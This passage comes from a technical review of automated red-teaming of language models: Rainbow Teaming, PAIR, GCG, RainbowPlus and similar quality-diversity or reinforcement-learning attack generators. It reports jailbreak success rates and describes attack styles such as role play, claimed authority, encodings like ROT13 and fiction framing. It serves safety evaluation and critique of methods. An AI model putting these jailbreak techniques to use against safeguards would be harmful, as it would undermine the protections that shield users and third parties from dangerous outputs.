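For example, the parent might be a role-play prompt about planning a crime, and the chosen cell might be fraud with misspellings. The mutator changes the subject to fraud, then changes the style from role-play to misspellings.

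To find the weak cells in step 2, the algorithm uses Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The fitness $F(z)$ of cell $z$ is the probability that Llama Guard gives to the stored response being unsafe. The chance of picking a cell is

$$p(z) \propto e^{-F(z)/t}$$

where $t$ is 0.1. A cell with a fitness of 0.2 is about 1,100 times as likely to come up as one with a fitness of 0.9, so nearly all the effort goes to cells without a working attack. (The paper's pseudocode leaves out the minus sign, which would favour the strongest cells, but its text clearly describes a preference for weak ones.)

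### Choosing the cell before writing the prompt

Unlike standard MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming picks the cell before the mutation, partly because sorting finished prompts would require a classifier, which could make mistakes. Without a target cell, the mutator might also mostly produce prompts in the easiest categories and neglect others. Picking the cell first also lets the search avoid cells that already have a strong attack.

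The drawback is that nothing checks whether the prompt fits its cell, so if the mutator fails to apply a style, the prompt still goes into the cell for that style. Q-DIG prevents this kind of error by using a judge model to check the style of each robot instruction. Rainbow Teaming's grid also fills more or less automatically, since any prompt that passes the similarity filter can enter an empty cell, even if the target model refuses it. Ordinary coverage therefore means little, and Samvelyan and colleagues instead report the attack success rate, here the share of stored prompts that draw an unsafe response.

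Two models judged whether the attacks succeeded. GPT-4 counted any unsafe response, while Llama Guard counted a response only if it was unsafe in the way the cell's risk category describes. The attack success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B was 92% as judged by GPT-4 and 95% as judged by Llama Guard. The Llama Guard result is good evidence that most prompts were in the right risk category, but the paper has no similar check for attack styles.

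### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

The judge compares two responses, without seeing the prompts behind them, and picks the more harmful one instead of scoring each separately. Language models can be biased towards whichever text comes first, so the judge compares each pair several times in both orders, and the majority choice is used.

Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons for comparing answers instead of scoring each one. Earlier research had found that language models' judgments match people's more often when the models compare two answers than when they grade one. Scores also have a maximum, so a cell can't improve once its prompt reaches that maximum.

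They tested this by replacing the judge with Llama Guard's probability, so that a new prompt replaced the old one if its response had a higher probability of being unsafe. This version did better than the original when Llama Guard measured success, but worse when GPT-4 did, because the search had found prompts that scored well with Llama Guard in particular. Many cells soon reached the maximum probability of 1, after which the archive hardly changed, while the version with the judge kept replacing prompts. The researchers also thought the scoring version's prompts were lower quality.

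Comparison also has weaknesses. The judge compares only the responses, so a prompt can win by asking for something more harmful, even if it gets past the model's training less reliably. The target model also answers each new prompt only once during the search, and its answers to the same prompt can vary. A prompt that usually fails can therefore take a cell through one lucky response, much as lucky goals can keep a position in MADRID's archive.

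To check the two automatic measures, four of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand. They agreed with each other 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore nearly as reliable as a second person, at least when the people had worked on the method.

Impossible tests are less of a problem here than in mazes or traffic, because a language model can always refuse. If it gives harmful instructions, a better response was available. Samvelyan and colleagues argue that their fitness coincides with regret because another prompt exists that draws a less harmful response. That alone would not prove that the model could have answered the first prompt better, but the option of refusing does.

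### Success against models from 2023 and 2024

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 rated about 92% of the stored prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The rate was also at least 90% for the larger 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-chat. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are evidence about the method rather than about current chatbots.

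A success rate of 92% applies to the prompts kept in the grid, not to all the prompts tried. A run had 2,000 iterations, and the paper gives the number of prompts per iteration as 16 in one place and 32 in another. A run therefore tried between 32,000 and 64,000 prompts to fill 100 cells, or at least 320 per cell on average. It usually took about two days on 128 to 256 GPUs.

The search could also choose what to ask for, since a cell for fraud accepts any request about fraud. It can settle on a request that the model happens to answer. The success rate shows that the search found a prompt that worked in nearly every cell, not that the model would comply with most harmful requests.

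The target model's system prompt, its standing instructions, strongly affected how often attacks succeeded. Llama 2 originally came with a system prompt that stressed safety. With it, the attack success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B fell from 92% to 51% as judged by GPT-4, and from 95% to 74% as judged by Llama Guard. Meta had withdrawn this prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. With a shorter prompt that stressed only helpfulness, the rates were 82% and 93%.

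Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether the archive helps by running two simpler versions of the search against Llama 2-chat 7B. The first ignored stored prompts and had the mutator write each new prompt from scratch. The second used stored prompts but kept each new one in its parent's cell, so a successful attack could not spread to other categories. Both had lower success rates than the full method, so an attack that works for one kind of request can evidently lead to attacks of other kinds. But the comparison covers only success rates, and the simpler versions might have found just as many kinds of weakness.

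### Comparison with PAIR

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an earlier method from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), looks for one jailbreak at a time. A person specifies a harmful behaviour, and an attacker model writes a prompt to elicit it. The target model answers with no memory of earlier attempts, a judge rates the result, and the attacker uses its full history of attempts to write a better prompt. PAIR is a kind of worst-case search that needs little computation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the work on PAIR, reports that PAIR finds jailbreaks within twenty queries, a more than 250-fold improvement on GCG, an earlier attack.

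Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming directly with PAIR on JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of 100 specific harmful behaviours. Rainbow Teaming produced ten prompts per behaviour, 1,000 in all. PAIR, with Rainbow Teaming's mutator model as its attacker, produced 2,000. A prompt counted as successful if at least one of four responses was harmful. The table gives the number of successful prompts, the number of behaviours they covered, and the similarity between prompts, where lower means more varied.

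| | PAIR, same mutator | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts, by Llama Guard | 14 | 66 |
| Behaviours covered, by Llama Guard | 11 | 41 |
| Successful prompts, by the benchmark's classifier | 1 | 8 |
| Behaviours covered, by the benchmark's classifier | 1 | 7 |
| Similarity between prompts (self-BLEU) | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Rainbow Teaming did better on every row, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the judge. It covered 7 behaviours by the benchmark's own, stricter classifier, instead of 41. The published version of PAIR, which used a different attacker model, covered 4 by the same classifier, so the gap between the best versions of the two methods may be small.

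The comparison also counts the prompts each method produced, not the attempts it made. Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 prompts were selected during a longer search, and the paper doesn't report how many attempts that search took. With the same number of attempts, PAIR might have come closer to Rainbow Teaming's results.

On JailbreakBench, only 66 of Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 prompts (about 7%) succeeded even by the more lenient classifier, whereas at least 90% succeeded on the open grid. JailbreakBench fixes the request, so the search can't replace it with an easier one from the same category. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less likely to produce a prompt for a specific behaviour, but they see this partly as an advantage because it makes the method less useful to someone with a particular harmful aim.

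### What carries over to other models

An attack that works on several models probably exploits something their training has in common. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the prompts from each of four models' finished archives on the other three models and on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives success rates as judged by Llama Guard, again counting a prompt as successful if any of four responses was unsafe. Rows show the model the search attacked, and columns show the model that then received the prompts.

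| Searched against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

Prompts were on average about half as successful on a new model as on the original one, but the results varied widely between models. Prompts from the two Llama archives worked fairly well on the more vulnerable Mistral and Vicuna, while prompts from the Mistral archive almost never worked on Llama 2. A simple attack is enough to fill a cell against a weak model, so there is little pressure on the search to find stronger ones. Testers therefore have to run the search on the model they want to assess, because an archive from a more vulnerable model could make it look almost perfectly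 safe.

Counting an attack as successful if any of four responses is unsafe also raises these figures. A prompt that draws an unsafe response a quarter of the time has about a 68% chance of drawing at least one in four attempts. This is a reasonable way to count, since real users can also ask again, but it does not show how reliable an attack is.

### A full grid of near-copies

The categories overlap. A prompt can use both role play and slang, and a request about hacking can also be about fraud. One effective wording could therefore spread across the grid with minor changes, so step 4 compares each new prompt with its parent. The comparison uses BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The search discards a new prompt if its score is above 0.6, which removed about 24% of the new prompts.

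Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search with and without this filter. They used self-BLEU, which applies the same measure within a set of texts, to see how similar the prompts in an archive were to each other. They also compressed each archive with a standard program, which shrinks repetitive text more.

| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, by GPT-4 | 92% | 99% |
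| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

Without the filter, nearly every cell held a successful attack, but the attacks were largely copies of each other. This version would score better on the usual measures for an archive, coverage of failures and total fitness, although it is less informative about the model. A developer who saw 99 failures across ten risk categories and ten styles might conclude that the model had 99 problems, when a few repairs might fix most of them. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that near-copies can still be useful, because they reveal an attack that works regardless of category.

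The filter reduces this problem but can't rule it out, because it compares a new prompt only with its parent. Suppose one parent produces two new prompts for different cells, and each has a BLEU score of 0.5 with the parent but 0.8 with the other. Both pass the filter, and the archive holds two near-copies. Comparing each new prompt with the whole archive would detect such near-copies and take little compute, since the archive has only 100 prompts.

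BLEU also measures only wording. Two prompts may share few words and still work for the same reason. For example, the model may be more likely to comply whenever a request is framed as fiction. A developer would fix both with the same training. The filtered archive has more varied text, which is useful for training data, but the paper does not test whether its prompts expose more separate weaknesses.

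### Repairing the model and attacking it again

Samvelyan and colleagues used the archives to make Llama 2-chat 7B safer. They ran the search against it 15 times, producing 1,500 prompts, and set aside the 300 prompts from three of the archives for testing. A larger Llama 2 model wrote safe refusals to the other 1,200, and they trained the 7B model on those refusals.

| | Before training | After training |
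|---|---|---|
| Success on the three unseen archives, by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success on the three unseen archives, by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| PAIR's success on JailbreakBench behaviours | 14% | 0% |
| Success of a new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |

Only about one prompt in 300 from the unseen archives still worked. But when the researchers reran the whole search on the repaired model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded.

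The three unseen archives came from the same search against the same original model, with the same grid and mutator, so they probably contained many of the same attacks as the training data. They test whether the model has learned to refuse the kind of attacks it trained on. A new search, however, can adapt to the repaired model. When the old attacks fail, it keeps trying others until one works.

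The training data had covered the whole grid, with 12 prompts for each of the 100 cells, but the new search still found a working attack in about 39 cells. Each cell is a broad category, such as fraud requests in slang, with a huge number of possible prompts, and a search may keep finding the same few. If ten different tricks work in one cell and the search nearly always finds the easiest three, then after 15 runs the developers will have trained the model against only those three. The model will pass the test because the unseen archives contain no others, and the next search could find a fourth. Coverage counts the cells where the search found a failure, but doesn't measure how many other failures remain in each cell.

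Alternatively, training could have created weaknesses that the original model did not have, in which case the first 15 archives missed nothing. Running the new prompts on the original model would have tested this, since any that also worked there would be failures that the first searches had missed. The paper doesn't report such a test. Either way, the attack success rate on held-out prompts badly underestimated how vulnerable the repaired model was to a new search.

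Samvelyan and colleagues expect that alternating between searching and training would improve the model further, but they tested only one round. It had little effect on the model's other abilities. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 22.4% to 21.9%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 41.2% to 40.5%. Its score from a model that rates helpfulness fell by about half a point. The paper doesn't measure whether the retrained model refused more harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which is a risk when every training example ends in a refusal.

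*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on Llama 3, lists Rainbow Teaming among the techniques that generated adversarial examples for safety training. It does not report how many examples came from the method or how much they helped. According to the same report, Meta also added "borderline" prompts, which resemble harmful requests but deserve a helpful answer, to the training data to reduce needless refusals, and its red team used an automated multi-turn attack similar to PAIR. Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), says that Rainbow Teaming was used to evaluate Llama 3 as well as to improve it.

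### Trivia questions and cyberattacks

Given suitable categories and a judge, the method can also search for failures other than jailbreaks. In one test, Samvelyan and colleagues looked for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B gets wrong. The descriptors were topic, question word (such as "who" or "when") and length. A larger model, Llama 2-chat 70B, also answered each question. A question got the full fitness of 1 only if the judge found it factual and preferred the larger model's answer. This rule excludes questions that are vague or have no answer, just as MADRID's reference policies exclude hopeless positions. It also excludes questions that both models get equally wrong.

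A question that failed this test could still enter an empty cell, with a fitness of 0.1, so that the search could build on it. By reusing stored questions, the search filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch. Its questions were also less alike, with a self-BLEU of 0.50 against 0.60. The cells that the from-scratch version left empty were mostly for short questions.

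In the second test, Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that make a model help with cyberattacks. One axis of the grid listed ten tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and the other grouped prompts into ten length ranges. For each of the four target models, the automatic judge rated all 100 prompts successful. Human experts then rated the results of one run per model.

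| Target model | Success by automatic judge | Success by human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 100% | 80% |

The automatic figures are high partly because the search and the final measurement used the same kind of judge, taken from the CyberSecEval benchmark. The archive kept prompts that this judge accepted, including those it accepted by mistake. The main experiments did not use GPT-4 in the search, which makes its 92% figure more trustworthy. The judge here combined Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B, and the experts disagreed with it most when these same models were the targets. The two models may have judged their own responses harmful too often, but one run per model is too little evidence to tell.

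## Later archives of language-model failures

A finished Rainbow Teaming archive holds one prompt per cell, so it can't show how many other attacks would work in the same category. Later searches changed what the archive holds or how it is organized. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) replaces the categories with two continuous scales, one for how indirect a request is and one for how much authority its writer claims. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves combinations of named attack strategies rather than the wording of prompts. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) doesn't use a grid.

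| | What a cell holds | Axes | What decides the cell | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Every prompt above the threshold | Risk category and attack style (10 × 10) | The search picks it before writing the prompt | Probability that the response is unsafe |
| Munshi and colleagues | The best prompt | Indirectness and claimed authority (25 × 25) | A language model rates the finished prompt | Highest of ten harm scores |
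| Mitra | The best combination of strategies | Strategy, encoding and length (6 × 6 × 6) | The combination itself and the prompt's length | Whether the response contains refusal phrases |

### Keeping every prompt above a threshold

In each iteration, RainbowPlus picks a stored prompt and a target cell at random and has a small language model write 20 variations to fit that cell. It drops variations whose wording is too close to the original and sends the rest to the target model. A judge model, Llama Guard 3 1B, then estimates the probability that each response is unsafe. RainbowPlus adds every prompt with a probability above 0.6 to the cell and never removes any. If four variations score 0.95, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, an ordinary archive keeps at most the first, while RainbowPlus keeps the first three.

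Rainbow Teaming's judge compares pairs of responses, and a new prompt competes with only one other. Dang and colleagues prove that this kind of comparison becomes slow when a cell holds many prompts, but their proof uses a version of Rainbow Teaming they defined for the purpose, in which a new prompt must beat every prompt already in its cell. Growing each of 100 cells from 1 prompt to 21 would take 21,000 comparisons in that version, against 2,000 separate scores for RainbowPlus.

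Scoring can also lead a search to prompts that score well mainly with its own judge, as Samvelyan and colleagues found when they tried it. Dang and colleagues measured success with Llama Guard 3 8B, a larger model from the same family as their search's judge, so both models may wrongly classify the same response as unsafe.

They also tested two variants that report a single prompt per cell, to match Rainbow Teaming. These are the attack success rates against Ministral-8B, with starting prompts from a public dataset called Do-Not-Answer:

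| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 54.4% |
| RainbowPlus, all stored prompts | 87.4% |
| RainbowPlus, median-scoring prompt per cell | 91.7% |
| RainbowPlus, highest-scoring prompt per cell | 95.6% |

The paper's summary pairs the highest of these rates with a count of 10,418 prompts, but that count is for the full archive, which has the 87.4% rate. Dang and colleagues measured variety only for the highest-scoring prompts, because the calculation would have taken too long on the full archive. Those prompts were about as varied as Rainbow Teaming's. We don't know whether the hundred or so prompts in a typical cell of the full archive are different attacks or rewordings of a few.

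RainbowPlus also made 20 attempts per iteration, while Dang and colleagues' version of Rainbow Teaming made one. The extra attempts explain much of the archive's size. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, they varied the number of attempts per iteration from 1 to 30, and between 24% and 29% of attempts entered the archive at every setting.

Another test on the same model used different thresholds. The last column multiplies the first two results to estimate how many stored prompts worked.

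| Threshold | Prompts stored | Attack success rate | Working prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 210 | 66% | about 139 |
| 0.4 | 159 | 81% | about 129 |
| 0.6 | 133 | 89% | about 118 |
| 0.8 | 102 | 94% | about 96 |

A higher threshold gives a better success rate but fewer working attacks. A developer who wants training data might prefer the lowest threshold and remove the failed prompts afterwards, even though that archive has the lowest success rate.

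### Comparison with GCG and other attacks

Dang and colleagues also compared RainbowPlus with nine other methods on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests. One of these methods, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request and changes them one at a time to make an unsafe answer more likely. It uses the target model's gradients to choose promising replacements, so it needs access to the model's internals. GCG searches for the worst-case string for a single request. These strings usually look like gibberish, so it is hard to tell from them why the attack works.

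On ten open models, RainbowPlus succeeded on about 94% of the requests on average, against 59.7% for GCG. Over all twelve models tested, RainbowPlus averaged 81.1%, against 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest competing method. But on GPT-4.1 Nano, RainbowPlus succeeded on only 6.0% of the requests, against 20.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo.

The results for the other methods on the open models came from earlier papers, so the conditions may have differed. RainbowPlus also rewrites each request to fit a randomly chosen risk category, so a success may be an unsafe answer to a different request from the one in the benchmark.

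### Indirectness and authority

Munshi and colleagues wanted to map where a model fails, not only list attacks. The map's first axis runs from direct to highly metaphorical requests, and its second from no claimed authority to that of an administrator. Each axis has 25 bands, giving 625 cells. The search starts with 100 prompts and makes 15,000 mutations. Half deliberately shift a prompt along one of the axes, and the rest make other changes, such as paraphrasing it or combining it with another prompt. GPT-5-Mini writes the rewordings and rates each finished prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes.

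Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, assess the response for ten kinds of harm, including violence, fraud and malware. The fitness of a prompt $p$ is the highest of the ten scores:

$$Q(p) = \max_{c} \text{score}_c(p)$$

A cell counts as a failure if its fitness is above 0.5. Munshi and colleagues compared this search with random prompts, GCG, PAIR and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), giving each method 15,000 queries. TAP works like PAIR but tries several rewrites at each step and drops the unpromising ones. The table shows coverage and the number of failing cells.

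| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5%; 30 | 1%; 3 | 5%; 0 |
| GCG | 7%; 173 | 35%; 0 | not tested |
| TAP | 42%; 255 | 26%; 68 | 30%; 0 |
| PAIR | 61%; 291 | 63%; 73 | 59%; 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 63%; 370 | 36%; 146 | 72%; 0 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR covered far more of the grid than MAP-Elites but found only half as many failing cells. That count favours MAP-Elites because it was the only method designed to search along the grid's axes. PAIR and TAP are designed to get an answer to a particular request, not to vary how much authority a prompt claims. The comparison gives little information about how many kinds of harm each method exposed.

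### Problems in the figures

The GCG result on Llama-3-8B can't be right as reported. Its exact coverage is 7.2% of 625 cells, which is 45 filled cells, but the paper lists 173 failing cells, and every failing cell must be filled. The 173 may be a count of prompts, but the paper doesn't explain it, so the figure can't support any ranking of GCG against the other methods.

The test of the fitness function also looks doubtful. Munshi and colleagues report that replacing the maximum over ten harms with a plain toxicity score lowers average fitness to 78% of its original value on all three models, although the models behave very differently. They argue that coverage should stay about the same and the other figures should fall in proportion, so the reported results seem more like estimates than the outcome of new runs.

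The paper reports no measure of variation between runs for its three main models. An appendix gives one for five other models, each with three runs and a smaller budget of 3,000 queries. The search found 95 failing cells on Claude Haiku 4.5 (standard deviation below 2) and 146 on Mistral Large 3 (standard deviation 77). The search's lead over PAIR on Llama-3-8B, 370 cells to 291, could be due to chance if results on that model vary as much as those on Mistral Large 3.

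The appendix also lists 28 cells that failed on all five of these models and 296 that failed on none. Its counts add up to only 489 of the 625 cells, so some are missing. Even where the counts are right, a shared failing cell means only that prompts with similar indirectness and authority worked on every model. The models may have given quite different harmful answers.

Munshi and colleagues conclude that failures form continuous regions, which they call attraction basins. On Llama-3-8B, 94% of the filled cells fail, so most failing cells would border other failing cells in any arrangement. GPT-OSS-20B is a better test because only 64% of its filled cells fail, and these were mixed irregularly with safe cells.

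### A ceiling at exactly 0.50

On GPT-5-Mini, the best scores of PAIR, TAP and MAP-Elites were all 0.50, and random prompts found nothing above 0.5 either. Munshi and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the model's strong alignment, but three different searches are unlikely to reach the same round number unless the scoring produces it. GCG also peaked at 0.5 on GPT-OSS-20B, where the other methods reached between 0.97 and 1.00.

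The settings suggest where the number comes from. Each judge gives a vote, safe or unsafe, and a confidence score, and the final score weights the votes and the scores equally. The paper does not print the formula, but if it is a simple average, a response that neither judge votes unsafe can score at most 0.5:

| Response | Share of unsafe votes | Average confidence score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
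| Both judges vote unsafe | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Neither does, high confidence score | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Neither does, low confidence score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

On this reading, the lack of failures probably reflects GPT-5-Mini's real resistance to these attacks, since the same searches easily broke Llama-3-8B. The value of 0.50 is an artifact of the scoring, because it is both the highest score possible without an unsafe vote and the threshold for a failing cell.

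The average score of 0.47 on GPT-5-Mini is harder to explain, because a refusal should score close to 0. Some judges may have reported how confident they were in their verdict, rather than how likely the response was to be harmful. If only one of the two judges did this, a response that both were certain was safe would score 0.50. Scoring a set of plain refusals would test this explanation. If they also scored near 0.5, the "uniform moderate deviation" that Munshi and colleagues describe would be an artifact of the scoring.

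GPT-5-Mini, the target model, also wrote many of the mutations and rated the prompts. If it avoids writing the kinds of prompt that would work on it, the search would miss them. Repeating the search with a different model writing the mutations would show whether this matters.

Low scores also affect coverage. The settings include a minimum score of 0.05 for an empty cell, so presumably a prompt that scores lower can't fill one. A cell could then be empty because the search never reached it or because the model always refused firmly there. This would explain why random prompts filled 33 cells on Llama-3-8B but only 5 on GPT-OSS-20B, even though a prompt's position depends only on its text. It would also mean that GPT-OSS-20B's low coverage is partly a sign of safety, whereas Munshi and colleagues suggest that the search had trouble reaching those regions.

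### What the two scales leave out

Munshi and colleagues call their grid a behavioural space, but both axes describe the prompt. By contrast, DeepHyperion's steering descriptors and the touchdown descriptor for Lunar Lander recorded something the tested system did. In Munshi and colleagues' grid, a prompt that draws a refusal can compete for the same cell as one that draws a full set of harmful instructions, and two prompts that draw the same harmful answer can be in opposite corners.

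Taking the maximum score over ten harms also hides which harms a prompt elicits. Suppose one prompt scores 0.9 for fraud and 0.1 for everything else, and another scores 0.9 for self-harm and 0.8 for violence. Both have a fitness of 0.9. If a third prompt in the same cell scores 0.95 for misinformation, it replaces whichever of the two is there, and the map looks almost unchanged even though the kind of failure has changed. An archive with 370 failing cells could contain 370 ways of asking for one kind of harm. Storing all ten scores with each prompt would at least let a developer see which harms the archive covers.

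The map is still useful for checking repairs. Munshi and colleagues put three defences in front of Llama-3-8B and retested the cells that had failed before. Of these, 76.5% still failed with a filter that blocks improbable-looking text, 70.0% when each prompt was reworded before it reached the model, and 27.3% with a defence labelled "constitutional" in the paper. The map also indicates which styles of request still get through, whereas a single success rate would only rank the defences.

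### Evolving named strategies

Each candidate in Mitra's search is a recipe with a main strategy, an optional second strategy, an encoding and a persona. A program turns the recipe into a prompt using fixed templates, and mutation changes one part of the recipe rather than editing the prompt's text. The six strategies are asking directly, role play, claiming authority, posing a hypothetical, imitating a longer conversation, and relying on encoding. The encodings are plain text and five simple disguises, such as ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The archive has 216 cells, one for each combination of strategy, encoding and prompt length, which is divided into six bands.

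The strategy and encoding labels are always correct because the program builds the prompt from them, whereas Rainbow Teaming doesn't check that a prompt fits its cell.

Mitra ran 30 recipes for 30 generations against GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and for 20 generations against Devstral-small-2, a small coding model without dedicated safety training. A simple program scored each response by looking for refusal phrases, giving 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous response and 1 for compliance.

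| Model | Best score | Strategies that reached 0.8 or more | Strategies that the model always refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small-2 | 1.0 | All six | None |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8 | Hypothetical, conversation | Direct, role play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.8 | Direct, conversation | Authority |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4 | None | None |

The search filled 36 of the 216 cells. The best recipes for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini combined a strategy with disguised text, and encoding alone drew only ambiguous responses from those two models. Mitra suggests that the disguise gets past keyword filters while the strategy gets past checks on intent, but did not test this.

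Each failure in such an archive is labeled with a strategy and an encoding, so a safety team can group failures, see which models share them and decide what to repair first. If most failures involve a cipher, for example, developers could decode messages before a safety filter checks them, which might fix failures in several cells at once. On Munshi and colleagues' grid, by contrast, a typical entry is cell (15, 8), where all five of their additional models failed. Its position indicates only a fairly indirect request with a modest claim of authority, so someone would have to read the prompts to know more.

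The scores are much weaker evidence than the labels. Mitra used one vague placeholder request throughout, to avoid handling dangerous material, and reports that the experiments produced no harmful outputs. A score of 0.8 therefore means only that the model did not clearly refuse. A manual check of 50 responses found that the program had misclassified about 12%, mostly by counting evasive answers as refusals. The paper's algorithm also allows only scores of 0, 0.4 and 1, but its main results include scores of 0.8.

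Claude's score stayed at 0.4, the fixed value for an ambiguous response. Mitra attributes this to Claude's tendency to acknowledge a request and then steer away from it, which gave the search no better prompts to build on. A judge with a finer scoring scale might have found differences among those responses. Mitra does not claim that Claude would withstand a longer search.

*Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2026) compares successive versions of Google's Gemma models, using a language model as the judge, and shares a code repository with Mitra's study. Attacks seeking misinformation succeeded 29% of the time on Gemma 2, 99% on Gemma 3 and 77% on Gemma 4. Attacks involving copyright succeeded nearly every time on all generations, but a second judge's ratings suggested that this result depends on the choice of judge.

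## Trained attack generators that keep no archive

Rainbow Teaming and its successors store the prompts they find. Another approach trains a language model, the attacker, to write prompts that make the target model fail. The result of a run is the trained attacker, which can write as many prompts as the tester wants. This approach has no grid to determine which prompts count as different.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a prompt $x$, the target model answers with $y$, and a judge model gives the answer a reward $R(y)$, which is higher for more harmful answers. Training makes high-reward prompts more likely. With no other incentive, the attacker tends to end up repeating a few prompts that work. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) suggest two reasons in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. The attacker maximises its reward by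 always writing its most effective prompt, so training removes the randomness that produced variety. The reward is also no higher for prompts the attacker has not written before.

### How far the attacks narrow

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this loss over three training runs. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, both open models. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker trained twice, then the target trained to refuse attacks that had worked.

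The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. An attack's reward $r$ was 1 if it succeeded and 0 if not, and training compared it with the average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 16 rewards for that request:

$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

If four of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so four copies of one trick get the same weights as four different tricks.

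Tava tracked diversity by having the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests after every update. An embedding network turned each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so similar attacks lie close together. Attack diversity retention is the average distance between attacks on the same request, divided by that average for the untrained attacker. A value of 0.75 means the attacks have lost a quarter of their original spread.

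| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Retention after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Retention after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Retention after round 12, attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The attacks became more varied at first in two runs, then lost more than a third of their spread while their success against the original target rose. Part of the fall comes from length, because longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings and the attacks grew longer during training. The strategies narrowed too. Framing a request as fiction or a hypothetical accounted for none of the untrained attackers' 20 successes, but for 63% of successes in the last three updates. Still, near-copies made up only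 13% to 21% of the final attacks, so the attackers had not collapsed onto a single prompt.

The three runs agree closely, which is good evidence that the result holds for these two models and 26 requests. It is weaker evidence for other requests, because every run used the same 26 and Tava never scored the requests set aside for a final test. He also decided when to stop after seeing that retention had fallen below 0.75 in every run, which may make the fall look more certain than it is. The measure depends on one embedding network, and no person checked the strategy labels.

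A second study, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), looked for the cause by comparing three versions of the training, with one run each.

| Version | Retention after 12 attacker updates | Retention after 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Target trains too | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Target stays fixed | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Target trains too, attacker's learning rate halved | 1.00 | 0.71 |

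The attacks narrowed even when the target never changed, so training the target may delay the narrowing but is not needed to cause it. From the first update onwards, successful attacks in all three versions were more alike than attacks overall. An attack that resembled an earlier success was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that resembled an earlier failure. By the end of the first version's run, more than 80% of its training attacks began with the same four words. Tava concludes that the narrowing probably starts with rewarding only success, but he did not test a different reward.

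One run per version is too few to measure the differences between versions. The first two versions were identical until the target's first update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 just before it. The planned analysis covered only the first 12 updates, and Tava extended the runs after seeing those results. The study also reanalyses the three earlier runs, so it is not an independent replication.

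### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues add a reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones, an idea they call curiosity-driven exploration. Their attacker $\pi$ maximises the average of

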